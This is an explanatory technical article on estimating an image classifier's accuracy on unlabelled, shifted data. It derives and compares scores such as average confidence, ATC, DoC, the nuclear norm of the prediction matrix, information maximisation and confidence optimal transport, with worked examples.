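# Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels from its whole output matrix: the nuclear norm, the Lp norm of logits and related scores

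## What does it mean to estimate accuracy without labels?

Unsupervised accuracy estimation means estimating how often a trained classifier is right on unlabelled examples. A classifier here is a model, usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Normally one measures its accuracy by comparing its predictions on a held-out test set with human-supplied labels and counting the matches. Once the classifier is in use, the incoming data often differ from that test set and have no labels.

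Researchers have proposed several scores for estimating accuracy without labels that need little more than the classifier's own outputs. Most of what follows is about two of them. The first is the nuclear norm of the output matrix, which Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) applied to this problem in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*. The second is MaNo, a different matrix norm that Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proposed in *MANO*. Both came after simpler scores that are computed for each example separately and then averaged.

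### Ten thousand new photographs

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has long been the standard test for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set of 10,000 new photographs in the same classes, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the first images, for uploads from a similar period and paid crowd workers to check the results under the original instructions. ResNet-152, a widely used image network, scored 78.3% on the old test set and 67.0% on the new one. With 10,000 images, chance explains only about one point of the difference.

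Recht and colleagues could measure the fall because they had labels. Someone with the same network and photographs but no labels would have to estimate from the network's outputs whether its accuracy is closer to 78% or 67%. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a practitioner who wants to use an X-ray classifier on data from a new hospital. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) train a skin-lesion classifier on one dataset and try to predict its accuracy on seven others from different institutions.

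The data on which a model trained, together with held-out data of the same kind, are the source. The new data are the target, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Most of the work described here assumes that source and target share the same K classes. The benchmarks use three kinds of shift:

- Synthetic corruption: a program blurs the source images, adds noise or changes the contrast. ImageNet-C does this in 19 ways at five severities, which makes 95 test sets.
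- Subpopulation shift: the classes keep their names but contain kinds of things that were absent from training, as in BREEDS, a benchmark that merges ImageNet's classes into broader ones.
- Natural shift: the difference comes from how people gathered the data, as with the new Flickr photographs, or with sketches and paintings in place of photographs.

A method that estimates accuracy well under one kind of distribution shift may not do so under another. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods on 29 test datasets and found that most do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

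### From logits to a prediction matrix

For each image the network first produces K raw numbers, one per class, called logits. They can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If $z_{ij}$ is the logit of image $i$ for class $j$, the probability is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{z_{il}}}.$$

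The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The prediction matrix $P$ has one row for each of the $n$ test images and one column for each of the $K$ classes. Each row contains one image's probabilities, which add up to one. For ResNet-152 and the new photographs, $P$ has 10,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

### The scores that came first

The most obvious score is average confidence, the mean of the largest entry in each row:

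$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j\, p_{ij}.$$

If a network is perfectly calibrated on the target data, exactly 70% of its predictions with confidence 0.7 are right, and likewise at every other level. Its average confidence over all predictions then equals its accuracy, so no labels are needed. But modern networks are often poorly calibrated, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* that the problem is worst on shifted data, which is where the estimate is needed. Networks are usually overconfident, so their average confidence is higher than their true accuracy.

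Average negative entropy uses every entry of a row instead of only the largest:

$$\mathrm{NegEnt} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

It is zero when every row puts all its probability on one class and falls to $-\log K$ when every row is uniform, so higher values mean more certain predictions. Unlike average confidence, it can't be read as an accuracy, because it is never positive.

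Guillory and colleagues proposed a correction to average confidence, the difference of confidences or DoC. With $S$ for source and $T$ for target, the estimate of target accuracy is

$$\mathrm{DoC} = \mathrm{Acc}_S - (\mathrm{AC}_S - \mathrm{AC}_T).$$

DoC takes the accuracy on labelled source data and subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target. This equals $\mathrm{AC}_T - (\mathrm{AC}_S - \mathrm{Acc}_S)$, so DoC assumes that the network is as overconfident on the target as on the source. If the network is overconfident by ten points on the source, DoC subtracts ten points from its average confidence on the target. When the shift makes the overconfidence worse, this correction is too small.

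Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It counts confident predictions instead of averaging their confidence. On labelled source data one looks for a threshold $t$ such that the share of examples with confidence above $t$ equals the source accuracy. The estimate for the target is the share of target examples above the same threshold:

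$$\mathrm{ATC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_j\, p_{ij} > t\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one if the condition holds and zero if not. Garg and colleagues also tried a version that puts the threshold on each row's negative entropy. Nothing guarantees that a threshold from the source suits the target, and the same paper contains a proof that no method can work for every kind of shift.

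A small example shows how far apart these figures can be. Take four images and three classes:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.05 & 0.05\\ 0.70 & 0.20 & 0.10\\ 0.10 & 0.85 & 0.05\\ 0.40 & 0.35 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest entries in the four rows are 0.90, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.40, so average confidence is 2.85 / 4 = 0.7125, or about 71%. The average negative entropy, with natural logarithms, is about −0.70. ATC and DoC also require the network's accuracy and confidences on the source images. Suppose the network was right on 80% of those images, its average confidence was 0.88, and 80% of the images had a confidence above 0.75. The ATC threshold is then 0.75. Only the first and third rows exceed it, so the ATC estimate is 50%. The DoC estimate is 0.80 − (0.88 − 0.7125) = 0.6325, or about 63%.

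Average confidence and negative entropy need only $P$. ATC and DoC also need labelled source data, which they must use again for each network. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, count this as a practical drawback of ATC for organisations that must choose among many newly released models, because the threshold has to be refitted for each one. The nuclear norm and MaNo don't need source labels.

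### How to judge a score

Researchers need labels to test whether a score tracks accuracy. They run one fixed network on many labelled test sets and compute the score for each without using the labels. They then plot each test set as a point on a graph, with the score on one axis and the true accuracy on the other. In their 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues plotted 95 corrupted test sets for each network, then added real-world test sets to the same graphs to see whether they fell near the line through the corrupted sets' points.

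Two numbers summarise the points. R², the coefficient of determination, measures how close they lie to a straight line. If $a_m$ is the true accuracy on test set $m$, $\hat a_m$ the value that the best-fitting line gives for it, and $\bar a$ the mean accuracy, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (a_m - \hat a_m)^2}{\sum_m (a_m - \bar a)^2}.$$

It is 1 when all the points lie on the line and 0 when the line predicts no better than the mean. Spearman's ρ ignores distances and compares rankings. One ranks the $M$ test sets by score and again by accuracy, takes the difference $d_m$ between the two ranks of each set, and, if there are no ties, computes

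$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

A ρ of 1 means that the score puts the test sets in exactly the right order, and −1 means exactly the reverse order.

R² and ρ both depend on the choice of test sets. If the sets run from slight blur to heavy noise, the accuracies cover a wide range, which makes a high R² easier to reach. With few test sets, ρ can take only a few values, so it hardly separates the methods. In the results of Xie and colleagues for RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, nearly every method has a ρ of exactly 1.000 and the few others have exactly 0.500, values that a ranking of only three test sets can produce. Before fitting the line, Deng and colleagues also apply a probit transformation to both axes, which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. This doesn't change ρ but can change R², so R² values from different papers are not always comparable.

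A score can also correlate highly with accuracy and still be a poor estimate of it. If a score were always half the true accuracy, R² and ρ would both be 1, but a network that was right 60% of the time would score 0.30. Something similar happens with real networks. For DenseNet-121 on the corrupted ImageNet sets, Deng and colleagues report a ρ of 0.984 between average confidence and accuracy. For the same architecture under synthetic ImageNet shifts, Garg and colleagues found that average confidence, used directly as an estimate of accuracy, was off by 24.62 percentage points on average.

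DoC is an even clearer example. For a fixed network, it differs from average confidence only by a constant, $\mathrm{Acc}_S - \mathrm{AC}_S$, so the two scores must rank the test sets identically, and in the 2023 results their ρ values do agree for every network. Yet in Garg and colleagues' ImageNet test, the average error was 24.62 points for average confidence, 13.55 for DoC and 3.34 for ATC. Recalibrating the network on source data first, by dividing all its logits by a well-chosen constant, narrowed the gaps and reduced the errors to 8.51, 7.90 and 2.53 points, respectively.

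ATC has continued to outperform DoC in newer work. Li and colleagues tested both methods on networks trained on data with very unequal class sizes. Averaged over three classification tasks with 197 shifts in total, the error was 10.40 points for DoC and 4.38 for ATC.

The goal differs between papers. Chen and colleagues define it as an estimate with a small absolute error. Xie and colleagues ask for a score that has a linear relation to accuracy. This is a weaker demand, because one still needs labeled test sets to find the line that converts the score to an accuracy.

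### One network or many

So far the network has stayed the same while the test sets changed. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, call this dataset-centric evaluation. A hospital faces this task when it wants to know at which new sites it can rely on a classifier it already owns. Model-centric evaluation aims to rank a pool of candidate networks by their accuracy on one unlabelled test set. In this case, each point on the graph is a network.

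A score that ranks test sets well for one network may not rank different networks well. If a network is equally overconfident on every test set, all its scores rise by the same amount and the ranking of the test sets doesn't change. Overconfidence can badly distort a ranking of networks, however, because the most overconfident network may score highest without being the most accurate. For any one network, DoC and average confidence differ by a constant, so they must rank test sets in the same order. That constant varies between networks, so the two scores can rank networks differently.

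Each of the four early scores, whichever task it is used for, averages a value computed separately from each row of $P$, and that value doesn't depend on which column holds the large entry. If we swap the first two numbers in the third row of the example above, the row becomes 0.85, 0.10, 0.05. The network now assigns all four images to the first class, whereas before it assigned one to the second. Average confidence is still 0.7125, and the other three scores are also unchanged.

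On a test set with K equally common classes, a network that put every image in the same class would be right only once in K times, however confident it was. Milder versions of this occur. On ImageNet-C, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how evenly four networks spread their predictions over the classes, and this evenness alone had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy. Evenness can't be computed from any single row of the output matrix, so the whole matrix may show something that an average over its rows misses.

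## What does the nuclear norm of a prediction matrix measure?

### Predictions that pile up in a few classes

To measure evenness on ImageNet-C, Deng and colleagues ignored the probabilities and kept only the predicted classes. For each corrupted test set they counted the images that the network assigned to each class and took the entropy of these counts. If $n_j$ of the $n$ images go to class $j$, the entropy is

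$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{n_j}{n}\log\frac{n_j}{n}.$$

$H$ is zero when every image goes to the same class and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when every class receives the same number of images. In the four-image example above, three images go to the first class and one to the second, so $H$ is 0.56. After the swap in the third row, $H$ is zero. Deng and colleagues call this spread across classes dispersity.

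The four networks whose dispersity had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy were two transformers (ViT and BEiT) and two convolutional networks (DenseNet-121 and a large ResNet), so the pattern isn't limited to one architecture. Deng and colleagues suggest that a distribution shift concentrates the network's internal features in a few clusters, which leads the network to assign most images to a few classes. The correlation is consistent with this explanation, but also with any other cause that concentrates errors in a few classes.

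ImageNet-C contains 50 images of every class, so a perfect classifier would predict each class equally often. A network that guessed at random would spread its predictions almost as evenly, so dispersity isn't enough on its own to estimate accuracy. In the 2025 benchmark by Deng and colleagues, the two scores based only on dispersity had an average R² of 0.914 and 0.935 with accuracy, compared with 0.984 for the nuclear norm, which also depends on confidence.

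### A training objective before it was a score

The nuclear norm came to accuracy estimation from domain adaptation, where a network is trained on labelled source images and unlabelled target images so that it works on the target images. A common technique adds a term to the training loss that penalizes high-entropy predictions on the target images, which pushes the network to put most of the probability for each image on one class.

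*Towards Discriminability and Diversity* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that lowering the entropy of predictions makes a model gradually assign images of rare classes to common ones. It moves an ambiguous image away from the boundary between classes and towards nearby images, most of which belong to common classes. The entropy term doesn't prevent this, because it is at its minimum whenever all predictions are certain, even if they are all the same.

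Their remedy was batch nuclear-norm maximisation. Networks train on small batches of images, and each unlabelled batch of $B$ images gives a prediction matrix $P_B$ with $B$ rows. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} - \frac{\lambda}{B}\,\|P_B\|_*,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}}$ is the usual classification loss on labelled images, $\|P_B\|_*$ is the nuclear norm of the batch's predictions and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Minimising this loss makes the nuclear norm larger. The labelled term is a safeguard, since it penalises a network that spreads its predictions over the classes at the cost of getting known images wrong.

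Cui and colleagues compared this objective with two that reward only confidence. One was the entropy term, and the other maximised the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. On Office-31, a set of office objects in 31 classes, average target accuracy was 83.8% with the entropy term, 84.0% with the Frobenius norm and 87.1% with the nuclear norm. Another test used 50 animal classes, ten of which had no labelled images. Accuracy on those ten was 7.2% with the entropy term, 9.2% with the Frobenius norm and 39.7% with the nuclear norm, while accuracy on the other forty differed by at most a point between the three. Because the two confidence objectives did about equally well in both tests, the nuclear norm's gain probably comes from the spread of the predictions across classes.

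*Exploiting Radio Frequency Fingerprints for Device Identification* (2025) still uses the nuclear norm in training. Its task is to recognise radio transmitters from their signals when the receiver changes, and it keeps the nuclear norm of the predictions on the target data above a minimum. That minimum depends on an estimate of how common each class is, so the method doesn't assume balanced classes.

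Deng and colleagues use the same quantity without further training the network. They compute one nuclear norm over a whole test set.

### From singular values to a score

Multiplying the prediction matrix $P$ by a vector $v$ of $K$ numbers gives a vector $Pv$ of $n$ numbers. The vectors $v$ of length one form a sphere, and the results $Pv$ form an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The lengths of its half-axes are the $D = \min(n,K)$ singular values of $P$, written $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_D \ge 0$.

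In practice, one can compute the singular values from the $K \times K$ matrix $P^\top P$, whose $D$ largest eigenvalues are their squares. The entry in row $j$ and column $l$ is $\sum_i p_{ij}\,p_{il}$. A diagonal entry, where $j = l$, is large if the classifier gives class $j$ a high probability on many images. An off-diagonal entry is large if the classifier splits its probability between classes $j$ and $l$ on many images.

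The rank of the matrix is its number of non-zero singular values, which equals its number of linearly independent rows. If every image gets the same probabilities, the ellipsoid shrinks to a line and only one singular value is non-zero.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. As Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, set out, the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares:

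$$\|P\|_* = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\sigma_i, \qquad \|P\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sigma_i^2} = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}^2}.$$

Rearranging the probabilities within a row can change the nuclear norm but not the Frobenius norm, whose right-hand form depends only on the values of the entries.

A larger test set has a larger nuclear norm, so Deng and colleagues divide it by the largest value it can take for a matrix of that size. That value follows in two steps. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than itself, and the squares in a row add up to at most one. With $n$ rows, $\|P\|_F \le \sqrt{n}$. Also, the sum of $D$ non-negative numbers is at most $\sqrt{D}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. Together,

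$$\|P\|_* \le \sqrt{D}\,\|P\|_F \le \sqrt{D\,n},$$

and the score is

$$s = \frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,K)\cdot n}}.$$

For ResNet-152 and the 10,000 new photographs, the divisor is $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 10{,}000}$, or about 3,162.

The four-image example has three classes, so its divisor is $\sqrt{12}$. Its singular values are 1.313, 0.823 and 0.181, which gives a score of 0.67. After the swap in the third row, the singular values are 1.516, 0.370 and 0.035, and the score is 0.55. The swap did not change the four earlier scores.

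Dividing by the upper bound removes most of the effect of test-set size, but not all of it when there are few images per class. In *Fast Batch Nuclear-norm Maximization and Minimization for Robust Domain Adaptation*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2021) drew random batches from a balanced set with 126 classes. When a batch had as many images as there were classes, 36.4% of the classes were missing from it. On such a batch, even a perfect classifier that was certain of every answer would score only about 0.77, because some classes get several images and others none. With ten images per class, it would score about 0.99. Deng and colleagues tested sizes at which this effect is small. They kept random subsets of 20% to 90% of each ImageNet-C test set, which leaves at least ten images per class on average, and R² stayed above 0.960 for the three networks they tried.

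### Four images and two classes

The nuclear norm is easiest to understand when the network is certain of every prediction. Each row then has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, a form known as one-hot. No image divides its probability between two classes, so every off-diagonal entry of $P^\top P$ is zero, and the diagonal entries are the class counts $n_1, \dots, n_K$. The singular values are their square roots, and

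$$\|P\|_* = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\sqrt{n_j}.$$

In *On the Equity of Nuclear Norm Maximization in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) derived this formula and proved that the norm is largest when the counts are as equal as possible. This is because the square root of a count grows more slowly as the count increases. Moving one image from a class with nine predictions to an empty class subtracts $\sqrt{9}-\sqrt{8} \approx 0.17$ from the sum and adds 1.

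Take four images and two classes, and compare these matrices:

$$P_{\text{balanced}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\text{collapsed}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\text{uniform}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The divisor is $\sqrt{2\times 4} = 2.83$. For the balanced matrix, the sum is $\sqrt2+\sqrt2 = 2.83$ and the score is 1. For the collapsed matrix, the sum is $\sqrt4+\sqrt0 = 2$. The uniform matrix isn't one-hot, but its rows are identical, so its only non-zero singular value equals its Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{8\times 0.25} = 1.41$. The table also includes the case in which three images go to one class and one to the other.

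| Predictions | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, two in each class | 1.41, 1.41 | 2.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Certain, three in one class and one in the other | 1.73, 1 | 2.73 | 0.966 | 1 |
| Certain, all in one class | 2, 0 | 2 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Uniform | 1.41, 0 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Average confidence is the same for all three matrices with certain predictions. Rank is 1 for the collapsed matrix, but it is 2 for both the balanced matrix and the three-to-one split. Zhang and colleagues used these matrices to show that the nuclear norm depends on how equal the classes are in size as well as on how many classes appear, a property they call equity. The score can therefore be misleading when the test set is imbalanced. If three of the four images belonged to one class, a perfect classifier would score 0.966 and a less accurate one could score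 1.

For $K$ classes and a number of images that is a multiple of $K$, the same calculation gives a score of 1 when the predictions are certain and balanced across classes, $1/\sqrt{K}$ when they are certain but all in one class, and $1/K$ when they are uniform. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, these scores are 1, 0.032 and 0.001.

Collapse is rarely complete, so suppose a network makes every prediction with full certainty but predicts only $m$ of the $K$ classes, each equally often. The norm is then $m\sqrt{n/m} = \sqrt{mn}$ and the score is $\sqrt{m/K}$, so a network that uses a quarter of the classes scores 0.5. On a balanced test set its accuracy can't exceed $m/K$, because it gets every image of the unused classes wrong. The square of the score is therefore the highest accuracy this network could have, which is one reason to expect the nuclear norm to fall when predictions concentrate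 in fewer classes.

The score does not depend on whether the predictions are right. Swapping the two columns of the balanced matrix leaves the singular values unchanged, so the score is still 1, but a network that was right on all four images would now be wrong on all four. Deng and colleagues saw a mild form of this with ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles, where confident mistakes kept the nuclear norm high.

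For every score in the 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues divided the logits by 0.4 before applying softmax. This raises the largest probability in each row, moving the row closer to one-hot. They found that it helped all the methods they compared and that the results were stable for divisors between 0.2 and 0.45. Sharper rows also make the nuclear norm depend more on the class counts and less on the network's original confidence.

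### What a higher score implies

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues argue that a larger nuclear norm implies both higher dispersity and higher confidence. They use the matrix's rank to connect the nuclear norm to dispersity, and its Frobenius norm to connect it to confidence.

The first half relies on the nuclear norm being the convex envelope of the rank, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds it. Recht and colleagues (2007) state this for matrices whose largest singular value is at most one. Prediction matrices usually have larger singular values, but one can rescale them. The link between rank and the number of predicted classes is weaker. Cui and colleagues (2020) treat rank as an approximate count of the predicted classes only when the predictions are nearly certain, because rows for the same class are then almost identical. Otherwise the rank and the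 number of predicted classes can differ widely. After the swap in the four-image example, the classifier assigns every image to the first class, but the matrix has rank 3 because its rows differ slightly. The sum of square roots is therefore a better reason than the convex envelope to think that the nuclear norm reflects dispersity.

The argument about confidence starts from the fact that a row's squared entries add up to 1 if the prediction is certain and to only $1/K$ if it is uniform. The Frobenius norm therefore runs from $\sqrt{n/K}$ to $\sqrt{n}$ as the predictions go from uniform to certain. It is a reasonable measure of confidence. Deng and colleagues then cite the inequalities

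$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\,\|P\|_* \;\le\; \|P\|_F \;\le\; \|P\|_* \;\le\; \sqrt{D}\,\|P\|_F$$

and conclude that a larger nuclear norm implies a larger Frobenius norm. Cui and colleagues, from whom the argument comes, had written more cautiously that the Frobenius norm "tends to be larger".

The inequalities don't support the stronger wording, because they only confine each norm to a wide range set by the other. When every prediction is certain, the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{n}$, but the nuclear norm can range from $\sqrt{n}$, if all the images go to one class, to $\sqrt{Kn}$, if they spread evenly across classes. The nuclear norm can therefore vary by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, or about 32 on ImageNet, with no change in confidence.

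The two norms can even move in opposite directions. Cui and colleagues work out the case of two images and two classes, where the first image has probability $x$ for the first class and the second has $y$:

$$\|P\|_* = \sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2+y^2+(1-y)^2+2|x-y|}.$$

Suppose that the network is certain that the first image is in the first class ($x = 1$) and undecided about the second image ($y = 0.5$). The nuclear norm is $\sqrt{2.5} = 1.58$ and the score is 0.79. If the network becomes certain that the second image is in the first class too ($y = 1$), average confidence rises from 0.75 to 1, but the nuclear norm falls to $\sqrt{2} = 1.41$ and the score to 0.71. This is desirable for detecting collapse, because the extra certainty only added to a class that was already predicted too often. However, it means that a higher score doesn't prove higher confidence.

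A weaker claim does survive. Combining the last inequality with the definition of the score gives $s^2 \le \|P\|_F^2/n$. The squared entries of a row also add up to no more than its largest entry, because each entry is at most the largest and together they sum to one. Averaging over the rows,

$$s^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{AC}.$$

Average confidence is therefore at least the square of the score. A score of 0.9 guarantees an average confidence of at least 0.81, so a high score requires confident predictions. A score of 0.3 guarantees only 0.09, and predictions with a score that low can still be completely certain.

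There is also a case in which the score and average confidence are equal. Suppose that the predictions spread evenly over the classes, every prediction has the same confidence $a$, and each row divides the remaining probability equally among the other classes. One singular value is then $\sqrt{n/K}$, and each of the other $K-1$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{K}}\cdot\frac{Ka-1}{K-1}.$$

The singular values add up to $a\sqrt{Kn}$, so the score is exactly $a$. For predictions like these, the nuclear norm gives no information beyond average confidence, and if the network is overconfident, the score overestimates accuracy by the same amount.

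A score of 0.71 can thus come from very different networks. One might spread its predictions evenly across the classes with a confidence of 0.71, and would be right 71% of the time if it were well calibrated. Another might be certain of every answer but use only half the classes, so its accuracy on a balanced test set would be 50% at best. A single line relating score to accuracy can fit both networks only roughly. The line fits well if confidence and dispersity fall together in much the same way from one test set to the next, which has to be tested by experiment because it doesn't follow from the inequalities.

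### The cost of the decomposition

Computing all the singular values of an $n \times K$ matrix takes a number of operations proportional to $\min(n^2K,\, nK^2)$, which is on the order of $10^{10}$ for 10,000 images and 1,000 classes. Producing the predictions with ResNet-152 takes far more, about 11 billion multiplications per image, or some $10^{14}$ for the whole set. Xie and colleagues list avoiding the singular value decomposition as an advantage of MaNo, but at this size the saving is a small part of the total computation. It would matter more with tens of thousands of classes.

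In training the decomposition has to be repeated for every batch, and Cui and colleagues reported in 2021 that it sometimes failed to converge. They replaced it with the sum of the lengths of the matrix's columns,

$$\|P\|_* \approx \sum_{j=1}^{K}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ij}^2},$$

when there are at least as many rows as columns. This is exact for one-hot rows, where the length of column $j$ is $\sqrt{n_j}$, and it lowers the cost to about $nK$ operations. Networks trained with the shortcut did as well as those trained with the exact norm, at 87.1% on Office-31 in both cases. As a score it would be riskier. For the uniform matrix above, each column has length 1 and the sum is 2, the same as for the collapsed matrix, whereas the exact nuclear norms are 1.41 and 2.

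## Which other whole-set scores combine confidence with the spread of predictions?

The nuclear norm is higher when predictions spread evenly over the classes, which makes sense as a criterion only if the classes are about equally common. Several other scores also combine confidence with dispersity, and some let the user choose the expected spread. The average probability of class $j$ over the test set is $\bar p_j = \frac1n\sum_i p_{ij}$, and $r_j$ is the share of images expected in that class. The shares $r_1,\dots,r_K$ form the reference distribution, which is uniform if every $r_j$ is $1/K$.

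### Spread alone

Two scores in the 2025 benchmark by Deng and colleagues measure only dispersity. Class entropy is the entropy of the average row,

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar p_j\log\bar p_j.$$

Class entropy is a softer version of the entropy of predicted-class counts from the 2023 paper, because it averages whole rows instead of counting only each row's largest entry. In the example with four images and three classes, the swap in the third row reduces the entropy of the counts to zero, but class entropy falls only from 0.95 to 0.79 because the classifier still gives some probability to the other two classes. Class entropy reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when the average row is uniform.

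Class transport distance, or CTD, is the smallest share of images one would have to move to another class to make the predicted shares $h_j$ match the reference. Every such move costs the same, so the distance has a simple form, which Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, derive for a closely related quantity:

$$\mathrm{CTD} = \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{K}|h_j-r_j| = 1-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\min(h_j,r_j).$$

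Deng and colleagues use a uniform reference. If the reference equals the true class shares, CTD can't exceed the true error, so 1 − CTD is the highest accuracy the network could have. For example, if 75% of the predictions go to a class that contains 50% of the images, at least 25% of the predictions are wrong. The network's real accuracy may be far lower than 1 − CTD.

### Information maximisation

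Information maximisation, or IM, subtracts the average entropy of the rows from class entropy:

$$\mathrm{IM} = H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{\bar p_j}.$$

Bridle, Heading and MacKay introduced IM in 1991, in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, as an objective for training classifiers without labels. They derived it as the mutual information between an input and its predicted class, and called it "firm but fair" because each prediction should be certain (firm) and the classes should get equal shares (fair). The right-hand form measures how far each row is from the average row. IM is zero when all the rows are identical and reaches $\log K$ when every prediction is certain and each class is predicted equally often. In the four-image example, the swap lowers IM from 0.25 to 0.09.

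Bridle and colleagues also warned that any classifier that divides the data confidently and evenly maximises IM, whether or not the division follows natural classes. They trained a classifier with ten classes on 30 points drawn from a single round cloud. The classifier split the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points, although the cloud contained no groups. Like the nuclear norm, IM can be at its maximum when every prediction is wrong, which is a weakness in an accuracy score.

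The formula has no visible reference distribution, but it does assume one. In 2010 Gomes, Krause and Perona, in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*, rewrote class entropy as $\log K$ minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\bar p$ and the uniform distribution. This divergence is a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. They then replaced the uniform distribution with one of the user's choice. Keeping the constant $\log K$, which they drop, the score becomes

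$$\mathrm{IM}_r = \log K-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar p_j\log\frac{\bar p_j}{r_j}-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i).$$

Suppose that three of four images belong to the first of two classes, and that the classifier is fully confident in every prediction. Plain IM is then 0.56 for the correct three-to-one split and 0.69 for an even split. With $r = (0.75, 0.25)$ the order reverses, with 0.69 for the three-to-one split and 0.55 for the even split. Deng and colleagues used plain IM when they adopted it as an accuracy score in 2023, and suggested adapting it when the class proportions are known.

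### Handing out a fixed supply of labels

Confidence optimal transport, or COT, estimates the error by giving every test image a label from a fixed supply. Lu and colleagues take the proportions of the supply from the labelled source data. Giving label $j$ to image $i$ costs the largest absolute difference between the image's row and the one-hot vector for class $j$. This always equals $1-p_{ij}$, because the other entries of the row add up to exactly that amount and none can exceed it. COT is the average cost of the cheapest way to hand out all the labels:

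$$\mathrm{COT} = \min_{T\ge 0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}T_{ij}\,(1-p_{ij}),\qquad \sum_{j}T_{ij}=\frac1n,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}=r_j.$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the share of the test set that consists of image $i$ with label $j$, and an image's share may be split between labels. The accuracy estimate is 1 − COT. For the four-image example with a uniform reference, this estimate is 0.58 before the swap and 0.43 after.

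Because the exact solution takes time proportional to $n^3$, Lu and colleagues solve batches of at most 10,000 images, each in about ten seconds, and average the results. An earlier paper on the method, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), described COT as based mostly on heuristics and observation, and the later paper added some theory.

The theory starts from average confidence. If every image could have the label the network predicts for it, the average cost would be one minus average confidence. COT limits the supply of each label, which can only raise the cost, so

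$$1-\mathrm{COT}\le\mathrm{AC}.$$

This holds for any reference distribution. Networks are usually overconfident under distribution shift, so a lower estimate is often better, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that.

The main result does assume that each class is as common in the target as in the source. Lu and colleagues call the distance between the predicted and true class shares the pseudo-label shift. It is CTD with the true shares as reference, so it can't exceed the true error. Under their assumption, COT is at least half the pseudo-label shift, however badly calibrated the network is. In the proof, giving an image a label other than its predicted class has a transport cost of at least 0.5, because a probability that isn't the largest in its row is at most 0.5. The share of images that must receive such a label is at least the pseudo-label shift.

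The factor of one half can't be improved. For example, a test set has two images in each of two classes, and a network gives two images the row (1, 0) and the other two (0.51, 0.49). It predicts the first class every time, so its accuracy is 50%. COT assigns the second-class labels to the two images with row (0.51, 0.49) at a transport cost of 0.51 each, which makes the estimated error 0.255 and the estimated accuracy 74.5%. That is only one percentage point below the average confidence of 75.5%.

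The result also doesn't limit how far COT can underestimate the error. If a network's predictions are certain, evenly spread across the classes and wrong on every image, the pseudo-label shift and COT are both zero, but the true error is 100%. Lu and colleagues write in an appendix that the "worst-case underestimate" is half the pseudo-label shift, but this is correct only as a lower bound on the estimate.

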